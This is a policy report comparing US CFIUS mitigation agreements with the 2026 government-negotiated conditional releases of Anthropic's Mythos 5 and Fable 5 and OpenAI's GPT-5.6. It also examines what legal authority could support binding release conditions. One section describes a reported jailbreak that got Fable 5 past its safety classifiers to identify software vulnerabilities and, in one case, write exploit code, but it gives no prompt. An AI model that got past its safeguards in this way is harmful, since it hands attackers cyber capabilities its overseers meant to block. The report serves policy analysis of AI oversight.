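# Negotiated mitigation agreements as a model for conditional release of frontier AI models

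## How CFIUS mitigation agreements work

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines foreign investments for risks to US national security. The Secretary of the Treasury leads the committee, whose members come from several federal departments and offices. When an investment poses a risk, CFIUS can let it proceed under a mitigation agreement, which sets binding conditions. These commonly limit who may see sensitive technology, place a government-approved officer inside the company, and give officials the right to inspect its premises and records.

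A government deciding whether to let a company release a powerful AI model faces a similar problem, because a ban gives up the model's benefits and unconditional permission leaves the danger in place. CFIUS has no authority over AI releases themselves, since it can act only when a foreign investor takes part in a transaction. Its agreements are of interest for their method, which American agencies have used for more than twenty years.

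### The committee and the transactions it reviews

An executive order created CFIUS in 1975 to monitor foreign investment. In 1988 Congress added section 721 to the Defense Production Act, giving the President the power to block foreign acquisitions. Concern about Japanese purchases of American defense firms largely drove that change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). CFIUS gained a statutory power to mitigate only in 2007, after a company from the United Arab Emirates had proposed to buy the commercial operations of six US ports. Its earlier agreements rested on the government's general authority to enter into contracts, according to Treasury officials cited in the Government Accountability Office's audit *Foreign Investment in the U.S* (2024). A 2018 act widened the committee's jurisdiction and required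 a plan for monitoring compliance with each agreement.

Nine departments and offices vote: Treasury, State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security, the US Trade Representative and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Director of National Intelligence supplies a threat analysis but has no vote. The committee's jurisdiction covers:

- mergers, acquisitions and takeovers that could give a foreign person control of a US business;
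- certain investments short of control in businesses that deal in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data;
- certain real estate transactions, such as purchases of land near military installations.

Filing is voluntary for most of these deals but mandatory for some, including certain investments in makers of critical technologies and some in which a foreign government holds a substantial interest. Companies have a reason to file voluntarily because a cleared transaction receives a "safe harbor," meaning that neither CFIUS nor the President will reopen it unless, for example, the companies made a material misstatement or materially violated a mitigation agreement. CFIUS can review an unfiled deal at any time. It reported to Congress that in 2025 it identified thousands of potential unfiled transactions, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings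 for nine.

### The possible outcomes

Companies can file a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a full notice, which starts a review of up to 45 days. If the committee needs longer, it investigates for up to 45 more days, which it can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. The clock stops when government funding lapses, and CFIUS says recent lapses held up active cases for more than 120 days in total. In 2025 companies filed 207 notices of covered transactions, and 114 of them went to investigation.

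A case can end in several ways:

- CFIUS clears the transaction without conditions, because it finds no unresolved risk or because another law already deals with the risk.
- CFIUS clears the transaction with mitigation. This happened with 15 notices in 2025, about 7 percent of the total.
- The companies withdraw. They withdrew 61 of the 2025 notices, but they refiled 51 of these, often to gain time for considering proposed terms. They abandoned the other ten deals, some for commercial reasons and some because the two sides found no acceptable terms.
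- CFIUS refers the transaction to the President, who has 15 days to announce a decision and may suspend or prohibit the deal. If the companies have already completed it, the President may order the investor to sell.

Presidents rarely prohibit transactions. The Congressional Research Service counts 11 prohibitions since 1990, two of which the government did not enforce. Prohibitions matter for mitigation mostly because companies negotiate with CFIUS knowing that one may follow if talks fail. The U.S. Code exempts the President's decision to prohibit a transaction from judicial review, so a company that refuses terms cannot count on a court to reverse a ban.

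### Finding a risk

CFIUS may not demand conditions simply because a buyer is foreign. The statute requires a risk-based analysis of the particular transaction, and CFIUS says that this analysis must include credible evidence of the risk. It has three components, which the committee's regulations define:

- Threat is a function of the foreign person's intent and capability to impair US national security.
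- Vulnerability is the extent to which the nature of the US business makes national security susceptible to impairment.
- Consequence is the potential effect on national security if the threat actor exploits the vulnerability.

CFIUS weighs several factors, including the threat an investor poses and the vulnerability of the business being bought. A hostile investor who buys a chain of bakeries presents a threat without much vulnerability, while a friendly investor who buys a maker of military sensors presents little threat even though the business is vulnerable.

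According to Simpson Thacher's *CFIUS Issues New Risk Matrix and Mitigation Guidance* (2026), the Treasury published a matrix on July 29, 2026 that applies this scheme to eight common categories of risk: critical infrastructure, cybersecurity, information security, personal data security, product integrity, proximity to sensitive sites, supply assurance and technology transfer. The technology transfer row is the closest to the concerns of AI policy. The threat in that row is a foreign person with the intent and capability to allow an unauthorized transfer of sensitive technology or know-how. The vulnerability is a US business that owns or develops such technology, including technology with military uses. The consequence is that the technology reaches foreign threat actors, and mitigation is meant to prevent the transfer, "whether intentional or unintentional".

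The matrix lists one set of sample measures for all eight categories, and CFIUS does not claim that any of them would suffice in a given case. A drafter can therefore use the matrix as a checklist of possible terms but still has to work out which ones address the risk at hand.

Before considering mitigation, CFIUS must also decide that other laws do not give the government adequate authority to deal with the problem. If export controls already prevent the feared transfer, for example, a mitigation agreement is unnecessary.

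### The statutory test for an agreement

Section 721 forbids CFIUS to enter into an agreement or impose a condition unless the committee determines that it "resolves the national security concerns posed by the transaction". In making that determination the committee must consider whether the agreement or condition is reasonably calculated to:

1. be effective;
2. allow for compliance with its terms in an appropriately verifiable way; and
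3. enable effective monitoring of compliance and effective enforcement of the terms.

The wording leaves some room to argue about how binding the numbered items are. Under the U.S. Code, CFIUS takes them "into consideration" when deciding whether the concerns are resolved. Its public guidance is stricter, listing them among the things CFIUS must determine before it may use its mitigation authority. The stricter reading is safer for drafters, because an agreement that nobody can verify is hard to describe as resolving the concerns.

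A hypothetical case shows how the requirements differ. Suppose a foreign firm buys an American chip designer, and the government wants to keep certain circuit designs from the new parent. A clause that bars the company from emailing the files would probably be ineffective if the parent's engineers could still walk into the laboratory and read them. A broader promise never to disclose the designs would be effective if everyone kept it, but an outsider would have little to check. Requiring the company to store the designs on a separate network that records every access would give outsiders evidence to examine. Monitoring and enforcement would require further clauses that give somebody outside the company a right to see the access records and set consequences for the company if the records show a breach.

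"Reasonably calculated" also implies a judgment in advance. CFIUS has to show that the terms suit their purpose, given what it knows when it signs, but it does not have to guarantee that the agreement will work.

### Negotiation, signature and monitoring

The Treasury designates one or more member agencies to lead each case, including any negotiation. It chooses them by expertise, so a deal that might endanger supplies to the military tends to go to the Department of Defense. Any member that concludes a national security concern is unresolved must recommend that the committee suspend the deal, refer it to the President or seek mitigation, and must propose or contribute to the risk analysis behind that recommendation.

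Officials then tell the companies about the risk and propose terms, and the two sides exchange drafts. In November 2024 the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2024) issued a rule changing how agreements are negotiated, effective December 26. Under the rule, CFIUS may set a deadline, as short as three business days, for a substantive response to each proposal or revision, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), a law firm's guide. Companies that need longer can ask for an extension or seek permission to withdraw and refile. Of the 61 withdrawals in 2025, 58 came after the investigation had begun, and in most instances CFIUS had already told the companies that the deal posed a national security risk.

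Mitigation can take several legal forms. The most comprehensive is a national security agreement, a contract signed by the companies and government agencies. CFIUS also uses letters of assurance, and it can impose orders and conditions without the companies' consent. This report, like GAO's audit, uses "mitigation agreement" for all of these. The companies normally sign before CFIUS clears the transaction, because CFIUS can clear a risky transaction only once the agreement has resolved the concern. The obligations also bind the companies' successors, so selling the business does not by itself end them.

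After an agreement is signed, the Treasury names at least one monitoring agency to check compliance. Since 2019 it has named itself and at least one other CFIUS member. GAO found that the other agency usually takes the lead and is the companies' main point of contact, while the Treasury serves as co-lead. The same department often negotiates the terms and then monitors compliance, which gives it a reason to avoid terms it could not check.

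The statute also requires a compliance plan for each agreement. The plan has to explain:

- which member of the committee has primary responsibility for monitoring;
- how that monitoring will work;
- how often compliance reviews will take place;
- whether an independent entity will conduct them; and
- what the government will do if the companies fail to cooperate with monitoring.

Agencies handled compliance plans differently when GAO reviewed them. Energy Department officials said they wrote a detailed plan for every agreement, with due dates for each document the company owed. Homeland Security officials wrote no separate plans and considered the agreements and internal guidance together enough to meet the requirement. Justice Department officials understood that the Treasury kept the plans for all agencies. CFIUS has since reported that all active agreements that took effect in 2025 have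 compliance plans, but that statement does not cover older agreements.

Monitoring usually begins with a "kick-off" meeting, where officials introduce the monitoring team and settle questions of interpretation. After that, the agency relies on periodic reports, contact with the company's compliance staff, outside audits and occasional site visits.

### Standard terms

CFIUS must keep companies' filings confidential, and most agreements never become public. Outsiders learn what the agreements contain mainly from the general lists that CFIUS publishes and from GAO, whose auditors read 19 agreements. GAO warns that its sample does not represent all agreements, but the main kinds of term are clear.

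| What the term governs | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer of technology | The company may not share specified trade secrets or technical information. | CFIUS |
| Access to data and systems | The parties write a security plan that protects systems holding sensitive data from the foreign parent. | GAO |
| Communication with the investor | The company adopts a policy on what information it may share with its new owner. | GAO |
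| Location | The company gives notice, and waits for the government's non-objection, before it changes where it stores data. | CFIUS |
| Product integrity | The company submits to periodic source code reviews and testing. | CFIUS |
| Supply | The company guarantees supply to the US government for a defined period. | CFIUS |
| Vendors | Only authorized vendors may supply certain products or services. | CFIUS |
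| Visits | The company obtains approval before foreign nationals visit the US business. | CFIUS |
| Ownership | The investor obtains approval before it increases its stake or its rights. | CFIUS |
| Scope of the deal | The parties leave certain sensitive US assets out of the transaction. | GAO |
| Reporting and inspection | The company reports actual or suspected violations and admits government inspectors. | CFIUS |

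Some terms go further and affect how a company is run. An agreement may require the foreign investor to be completely passive, with a proxy holder or voting trustee representing it in governing the business. In a recent and unusual case, President Biden prohibited the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel, but President Trump later allowed the purchase under a national security agreement. The US government received a "golden share", which Dechert says carries consent rights over specified matters affecting U.S. Steel. The case also shows that whether a deal is considered mitigable can depend on the administration.

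Breaching any of these terms can lead to a fine, which for a material provision can reach $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to Chambers' *Investing In... 2026*.

### The people who watch compliance

Agreements create several oversight roles, and the names are easy to confuse.

- A security officer is a company employee, approved by the government, who oversees daily compliance and reports violations.
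- A security director is a government-approved member of the company's board who keeps its strategic decisions consistent with the agreement.
- A third-party monitor is an outside firm, paid by the company, that follows compliance continuously and reports to the government.
- A third-party auditor is an outside firm, also paid by the company, that judges whether the company complied over a fixed past period.

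One agreement GAO examined gave the company 14 days to nominate a security officer, who had to live in the US, hold only US citizenship and be eligible for a Secret clearance. Another required the company to replace certain software and hire a monitor to review the replacement on site. A monitor suited this task better than an auditor because the government wanted to know how the work was going while there was still time to correct it.

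Of the 19 agreements in the sample, 17 required the company to hire personnel who met specific criteria and 16 gave the government rights of access and inspection. Eleven required specific policies or procedures, and only eight required an outside firm. Judging by this small sample, CFIUS relies first on people inside the company and its own inspection rights, and brings in third parties when a case seems to need them.

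### The growth in the number of agreements

About five mitigation agreements were active at the end of 2000. By the end of 2022 there were almost 230, roughly four times as many as ten years earlier. Treasury officials attributed the growth to the mitigation power of 2007, a rise in filings from about 2015 and the wider jurisdiction Congress granted in 2018. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2025), using the committee's reporting, puts the number at 246 at the end of 2023. There were 234 at the end of 2025, so the growth has at least paused.

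The total is large mainly because agreements generally have no end date, so each year's new ones add to those still in force. In 2025 CFIUS terminated 23 agreements and conditions and materially modified four.

CFIUS's annual mitigation figures include measures adopted for purposes other than clearing a deal. CFIUS adopted measures or conditions for 25 of the notices filed in 2025, of which 15 were clearances with mitigation agreements. The other ten appear to be two agreements and five sets of conditions for deals that the companies were abandoning, and three sets of interim measures that applied while CFIUS was still examining the transaction. The interim measures are relevant to AI, where a government may learn of a danger after a product is already in use and want protection before it has finished its assessment.

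### Terms from AI

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A model that qualifies one year may be ordinary the next, which matters for any agreement meant to last.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They are expensive to produce, but they are stored as computer files, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. A company can offer a model to the public in two ways. It can keep the weights on servers it controls and let customers send requests over the internet, often through a programming interface (API). The developer can then see the requests, refuse some customers, change the safeguards or withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. Users can then run the model on their own machines, alter it and remove its safeguards, and the developer has no practical way to recall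 the copies.

A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, blocking those it classifies as harmful, such as a request for help making a biological weapon. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. It may be as simple as presenting a forbidden request as part of a story, and one person's method can spread quickly to others.

Conditional release means making a model available only under stated conditions on users, uses, safeguards or reporting. For instance, a developer might give only vetted security researchers access, or open the model to everyone but use a classifier to block certain subjects. These conditions can be the company's own policy, which it may change at will, or obligations to a government.

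## The conditional releases of Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government limited who could use two companies' newest frontier models. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to withhold Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 from foreign nationals, and lifted the order after Anthropic made commitments about security and future releases. That month the White House also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers first. These arrangements are the closest the United States has come to a mitigation agreement for a frontier model, although officials and companies have published few of the terms.

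The main dates are:

- **June 9:** Anthropic releases Mythos 5 and Fable 5.
- **June 12:** Commerce issues its export control directive, and Anthropic withdraws both models.
- **June 26:** Commerce allows Mythos 5 for a list of organizations. OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on the same day.
- **June 30:** Commerce withdraws the remaining controls on Anthropic's models.
- **July 1:** Anthropic restores access.
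- **July 9:** OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public.

### Voluntary testing before June

Government testers already had access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let evaluators test models before and after public release. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with weakened or missing safeguards so that evaluators can measure what the underlying model can do.

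These agreements give officials information. NIST mentions "voluntary product improvements" as one result, but it mentions no power to delay a release or require a repair. In CFIUS terms, the testing helps with the risk analysis, which comes before anyone drafts conditions. The public may also see less of the results than before. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on leading models' capabilities.

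An executive order of June 2 called for a wider voluntary framework that would give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before its release. Agencies had until August to design it, so it did not yet exist when the dispute with Anthropic began.

### Anthropic's own restrictions

Anthropic had been limiting access to this family of models since April, when it shared the first Mythos model with selected companies and institutions and warned that wider distribution was too risky because the model was so skilled at finding software vulnerabilities. By early June, about 200 firms had access through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only program for defensive cybersecurity, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

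Mythos 5 and Fable 5, both released on June 9, share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone, with classifiers that block many requests about cybersecurity and biology and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also required 30-day retention of Fable 5 customers' data so that it could investigate jailbreaks. Both releases were therefore conditional from the start, but Anthropic had written the conditions and could change them.

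### Why a rule about foreign nationals shut out everyone

The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg News, which saw a copy of the letter, described a license requirement that would last "until further notice" and a threat of criminal and civil penalties, in a report carried by News Times as *Lutnicks letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane.

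Export controls traditionally cover items that move from one country to another, but Anthropic's weights stayed on its servers, and foreign customers could only send requests to the model. The directive also relied on the idea of a "deemed export", which treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export even if that person is in the United States. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), it is still debatable whether existing authorities support applying this idea to a hosted model.

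Anthropic could not apply such a rule only to the users it covered. A French student in Boston would have lost access while an American living in Paris kept it, and Anthropic could not determine a customer's nationality from an email address or internet connection. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Anthropic therefore suspended both models for all users.

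CFIUS agreements also restrict foreign nationals, for example by requiring approval before they visit a site. Those rules are workable because the group is small and its members' passports can be checked. Fable 5 was open to the general public, so a condition that applied only to foreign nationals had the effect of a ban. The directive functioned like a CFIUS interim measure, except that Commerce imposed it after the release.

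### The reported bypass

Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. The directive came after the researchers' report reached the government.

Anthropic considered the finding minor. In its tests, several weaker models identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to block some harmless requests as a safety margin, and it believed the bypass had let through only requests within that margin. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior.

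Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the model, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The Amazon report had persuaded officials that more dangerous jailbreaks were close, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that officials also complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

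Both positions can be partly right. Anthropic's tests concern what this bypass produced, and the evidence on that point favors the company. CyberScoop also found that the capabilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives called the threat overstated in an open letter. But Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Fable 5 differs from it only in its safeguards. An official could reasonably treat a small failure in those safeguards as a warning of a larger one.

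It is harder to judge how likely the larger failure was, because Commerce has not published its assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and identified CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. He also said that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. CFIUS, by contrast, tells the companies about the risk when it proposes terms.

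### The partial clearance of June 26

Two weeks of intensive talks followed. Tom Brown, a co-founder and chief compute officer of Anthropic, met Lutnick and other senior officials, while chief executive Dario Amodei took a hands-off role to reduce friction. Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns, according to people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz.

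On June 26, Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to the organizations listed in an annex to the letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that these were more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The permission also covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic.

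This solved the practical problem with the first directive. Anthropic can check whether an organization is on a list before opening an account for it, and no longer has to establish each user's citizenship. However, Anthropic and the government now depend on each listed organization to control its own staff.

Commerce cleared Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, first and left Fable 5 under restriction. The letter as reported does not explain the order, but the difference in safeguards is a plausible reason. Protection for Mythos 5 came mainly from knowing who its users were, while Fable 5 depended on the classifiers that were in dispute.

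The choice of users also partly resembled the threat part of a CFIUS risk analysis, which looks at a foreign party's intent and capability. Semafor reported that US officials had expressed concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, and that they had a South Korean telecommunications company in mind.

Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Axios, which saw the letter, noted that he did not elaborate, and Wingrove and Metz could not establish what steps had satisfied the government.

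### The commitments of June 30

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. His letter of June 30 lists three commitments by Anthropic, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*:

1. Anthropic will proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models.
2. It will work diligently with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models.
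3. It will inform the government of any malicious activity.

None of these, as reported, would let a monitor decide with confidence whether the company had complied. The first sets no standard for what counts as a risk and no deadline for fixing one. The second ambitiously covers models that do not exist yet, but working "on releases" could mean anything from a phone call to waiting for approval. The third, read literally, would cover every fraudulent email a user tries to write, and the reported wording gives no threshold, time limit or recipient for these notices.

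Anthropic published four commitments of its own on the same day. They are more detailed.

| Commitment | What Anthropic offered | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | Government partners may test important new models and their safeguards before broad release, with Anthropic staff helping. | Who decides which models qualify, how early access begins, and whether Anthropic will wait for the results. |
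| Information about safeguards | Anthropic will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and misuse, share new safeguards for testing, and send threat reports before it publishes them. | What counts as significant, and how many hours or days Anthropic has. |
| Joint research | Anthropic will provide dedicated teams and computing power for government testing and research. | How much of each, and for how long. |
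| Industry standard | Anthropic will work with officials and other developers on a shared voluntary standard. | When the standard is due, and what happens if a developer declines to join. |

The two lists overlap, but no published document explains whether Anthropic's list details its promises to Lutnick or adds to them. Anthropic wrote that its four commitments reflect both existing work and new proposals, so it is also unclear how much the government gained from the dispute.

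The most definite change, which neither list includes, is a new classifier that Anthropic trained against the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and accepted that it would interrupt more harmless coding work. Anthropic also reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". It is not public whether Anthropic must keep this classifier or tell anyone before weakening it.

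In the June 30 letter, Commerce reserved the right to reconsider and to reimpose the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as quoted by Spencer Fane. The second condition brings the arrangement close to mitigation, since permission to operate now depends on Anthropic's conduct. The first lets Commerce act even if Anthropic keeps all its commitments. A company that complies with a CFIUS agreement is in a stronger position because it has the safe harbor.

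The government also retained influence after the license requirement ended. Commerce had just withdrawn its controls on Mythos 5 as well, but Anthropic said in its June 30 announcement that it was still coordinating with officials about extending the model to more of its Glasswing partners at home and abroad.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

The White House's science and technology policy office and its Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 so that the government could test the model's security first, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI had been planning an open launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that on June 26 the company instead gave around 20 companies access to the model's three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna.

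Accounts differ on who chose the companies given access. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* refers to a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds as if OpenAI only notified the government. But according to Quartz, chief executive Sam Altman wrote in a memo to employees that the government was approving access customer by customer. The difference would matter in a written agreement, because the government could veto a customer only if the company had to obtain its approval, not just notify it.

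OpenAI said that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. But it accepted the step as the surest way to achieve a broad release within weeks. Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

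OpenAI also wanted to learn from the preview whether GPT-5.6's safeguards would stop misuse without getting in the way of legitimate work. Classifiers check the model's answers as it generates them, and in riskier cases the system can pause while a larger model reviews the conversation.

OpenAI widened access after CAISI did further testing and the company met with officials. It sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reported that the company announced late on July 7 that it would launch the model publicly on July 9, and that it began expanding the preview globally in the meantime. The limited phase lasted 13 days.

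Accounts differ on whether the government gave permission. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the launch. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases. But a week earlier, according to CyberScoop, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

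According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its restrictions as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the action against Anthropic two weeks earlier implicitly threatened every other developer. Kessler's testimony gives this reading some support. He told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the voluntary pathway. Companies negotiating with CFIUS face similar pressure because the President may prohibit their deal, but in their case a statute sets out how that can happen.

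### Comparison with a CFIUS agreement

The table compares the published terms with the usual contents of a CFIUS agreement. "None published" means only that no public account mentions such a term.

| Item | CFIUS agreement | Anthropic after June 30 | GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named monitor | The Treasury and normally one other agency check compliance. | None published. Anthropic mentions "designated government partners". | None published. CAISI tested the models. |
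| Approved officer | Many agreements require a security officer whom the government approves. | None published. Anthropic offers staff to assist evaluators. | None published. OpenAI sent experts to answer questions. |
| Audit | Some agreements require an outside auditor. | None published. CAISI tested the safeguards before the relaunch. | None published. |
| Inspection right | Most agreements that GAO read give officials access to premises and records. | None published. Anthropic offers early access to models and safeguards. | None published. |
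| Penalty | CFIUS can impose fines, and a material breach can reopen the deal. | Commerce may reimpose the license requirement. No account mentions a fine for breaking the commitments. | None published. |
| End date | Usually none. | None published. | OpenAI expected the preview to last weeks, and it ended on July 9. |

Only a few omissions are known. Spencer Fane's lawyers found that the June 30 letter sets no criteria for reimposing controls and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. It also does not require anyone to warn customers, who had lost a product overnight without any say. If the White House is right that companies needed no permission, the release of GPT-5.6 had no binding condition to monitor or enforce.

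Much more is unpublished, including the detailed terms of Anthropic's commitments, the protocols and standards they refer to, and the test results that officials wanted before GPT-5.6 could go further. Six days after the directive, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) had to describe the government's action from public accounts and conversations with experts. The undisclosed terms could include a security officer, an auditor or a right of inspection, but this seems unlikely. Anthropic's announcement is detailed enough to mention a new program for reporting jailbreaks, and an official stationed inside the company would have been a bigger concession and a useful one for Lutnick to advertise.

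Most CFIUS agreements are confidential, like the terms of these releases. Officials negotiated the releases with one company at a time, and a software trade group's representative complained of a "one-off license process", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Every CFIUS agreement is a one-off too. However, CFIUS negotiates under a public statute and reports to Congress each year on how many agreements it has made, and GAO's auditors have read a sample of them. No comparable outsider has reported on the terms that Anthropic accepted.

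### Later disclosures

Most of the information that has emerged since July concerns the general testing framework that the June executive order called for. The administration finalized the framework in August but still had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Several senators wrote to ask for details.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, and the government produced 132 pages in September. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus described the pages as revealing the framework "very partly". The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement between the administration and the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration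 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The withheld papers may contain some of the protocols and standards that Anthropic promised to help develop. They might not show whether Anthropic has kept its promises, and neither Commerce nor Anthropic appears to have reported publicly on compliance with the June 30 commitments.

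## Finding the legal authority for a binding agreement

CFIUS cannot review an American developer's decision to release its own model, because its statute covers only transactions that involve a foreign person. A binding agreement about such a release therefore needs a different legal basis. Export controls, federal contracts, state laws and European law each provide part of the authority that CFIUS has, but none gives an American agency a clear power to block a release and then negotiate terms for allowing it.

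### The limit of CFIUS's jurisdiction

The U.S. Code limits CFIUS to "covered transactions". Besides foreign takeovers, these include smaller investments that give a foreign person a board seat or access to nonpublic technical information. The definition refers to the "release of critical technologies" only as a decision that a foreign investor might gain influence over. A customer who pays to send requests to a model doesn't acquire a stake in the developer or any role in its decisions.

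CFIUS could become involved if, for instance, a foreign fund bought a small stake in a developer and received a board seat. It might require the developer to keep the fund's staff away from the model weights. However, its conditions must address the risk that the investment creates, and a clause about which American customers may use the developer's next model would be unrelated to the investor.

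### Why companies accept CFIUS's terms

Companies that close a deal without CFIUS's clearance risk a forced sale. In February 2026 the Justice Department sued to enforce a presidential order requiring two Chinese companies, Suirui Group and Suirui International, to give up their interests in Jupiter Systems. The department described the suit as the first of its kind in a federal district court, according to Dechert.

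An agency that wants to negotiate over a model needs the power to stop its release and a reliable assurance to offer in return. In CFIUS reviews, the presidential ban and the safe harbor serve these purposes. The agency must be able to use its power before the weights are published, because no order can retrieve them afterward. CFIUS has more time, since a president can order an investor to sell a company years after the purchase.

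| Possible authority | What the government can require | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Export control letter | A license before foreign persons receive a named product | Does not cover American users in the United States, and may not cover access to a hosted model |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Nothing from developers | Participation is voluntary |
| Federal contract | Whatever the company agrees to | The company may decline to sign |
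| California and New York laws | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | No approval of individual releases |
| EU AI Act | Evaluation of models and limits on their sale in the EU | No authority for American agencies |
| New federal statute | Whatever Congress enacts within the Constitution | Congress has not passed one |

### Export control letters

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, can privately notify a company that it now needs a license to export something, using what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that these letters take effect immediately and without public comment, and that BIS has used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to S&P Global, the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications, do not have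 to approve the letters.

The June 12 letter to Anthropic extended export controls to AI models and access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this step unprecedented. The letter brought the company into negotiations, and Commerce could relax the controls in stages as talks progressed.

The Commerce letter's legal basis is weaker. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses and users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter applied to foreign nationals of every country. Commerce also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A better-drafted letter could name the countries of concern, but Commerce would still have to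 show that using a hosted model counts as an export.

The deemed export rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code, and a Fable user never sees the weights or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations.

Commerce could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a very large number of questions. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer executes, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answers are probably not a controlled release just because they could be used for distillation.

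Rozenshtein finds it more plausible that Commerce has authority over the model's answers. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, which could cover instructions for building certain cyberattack tools. On this theory, Commerce could control particular answers, but it could justify banning all foreign use only if the model's safeguards could not stop those answers. The case would then depend on the disputed evidence about the Amazon bypass.

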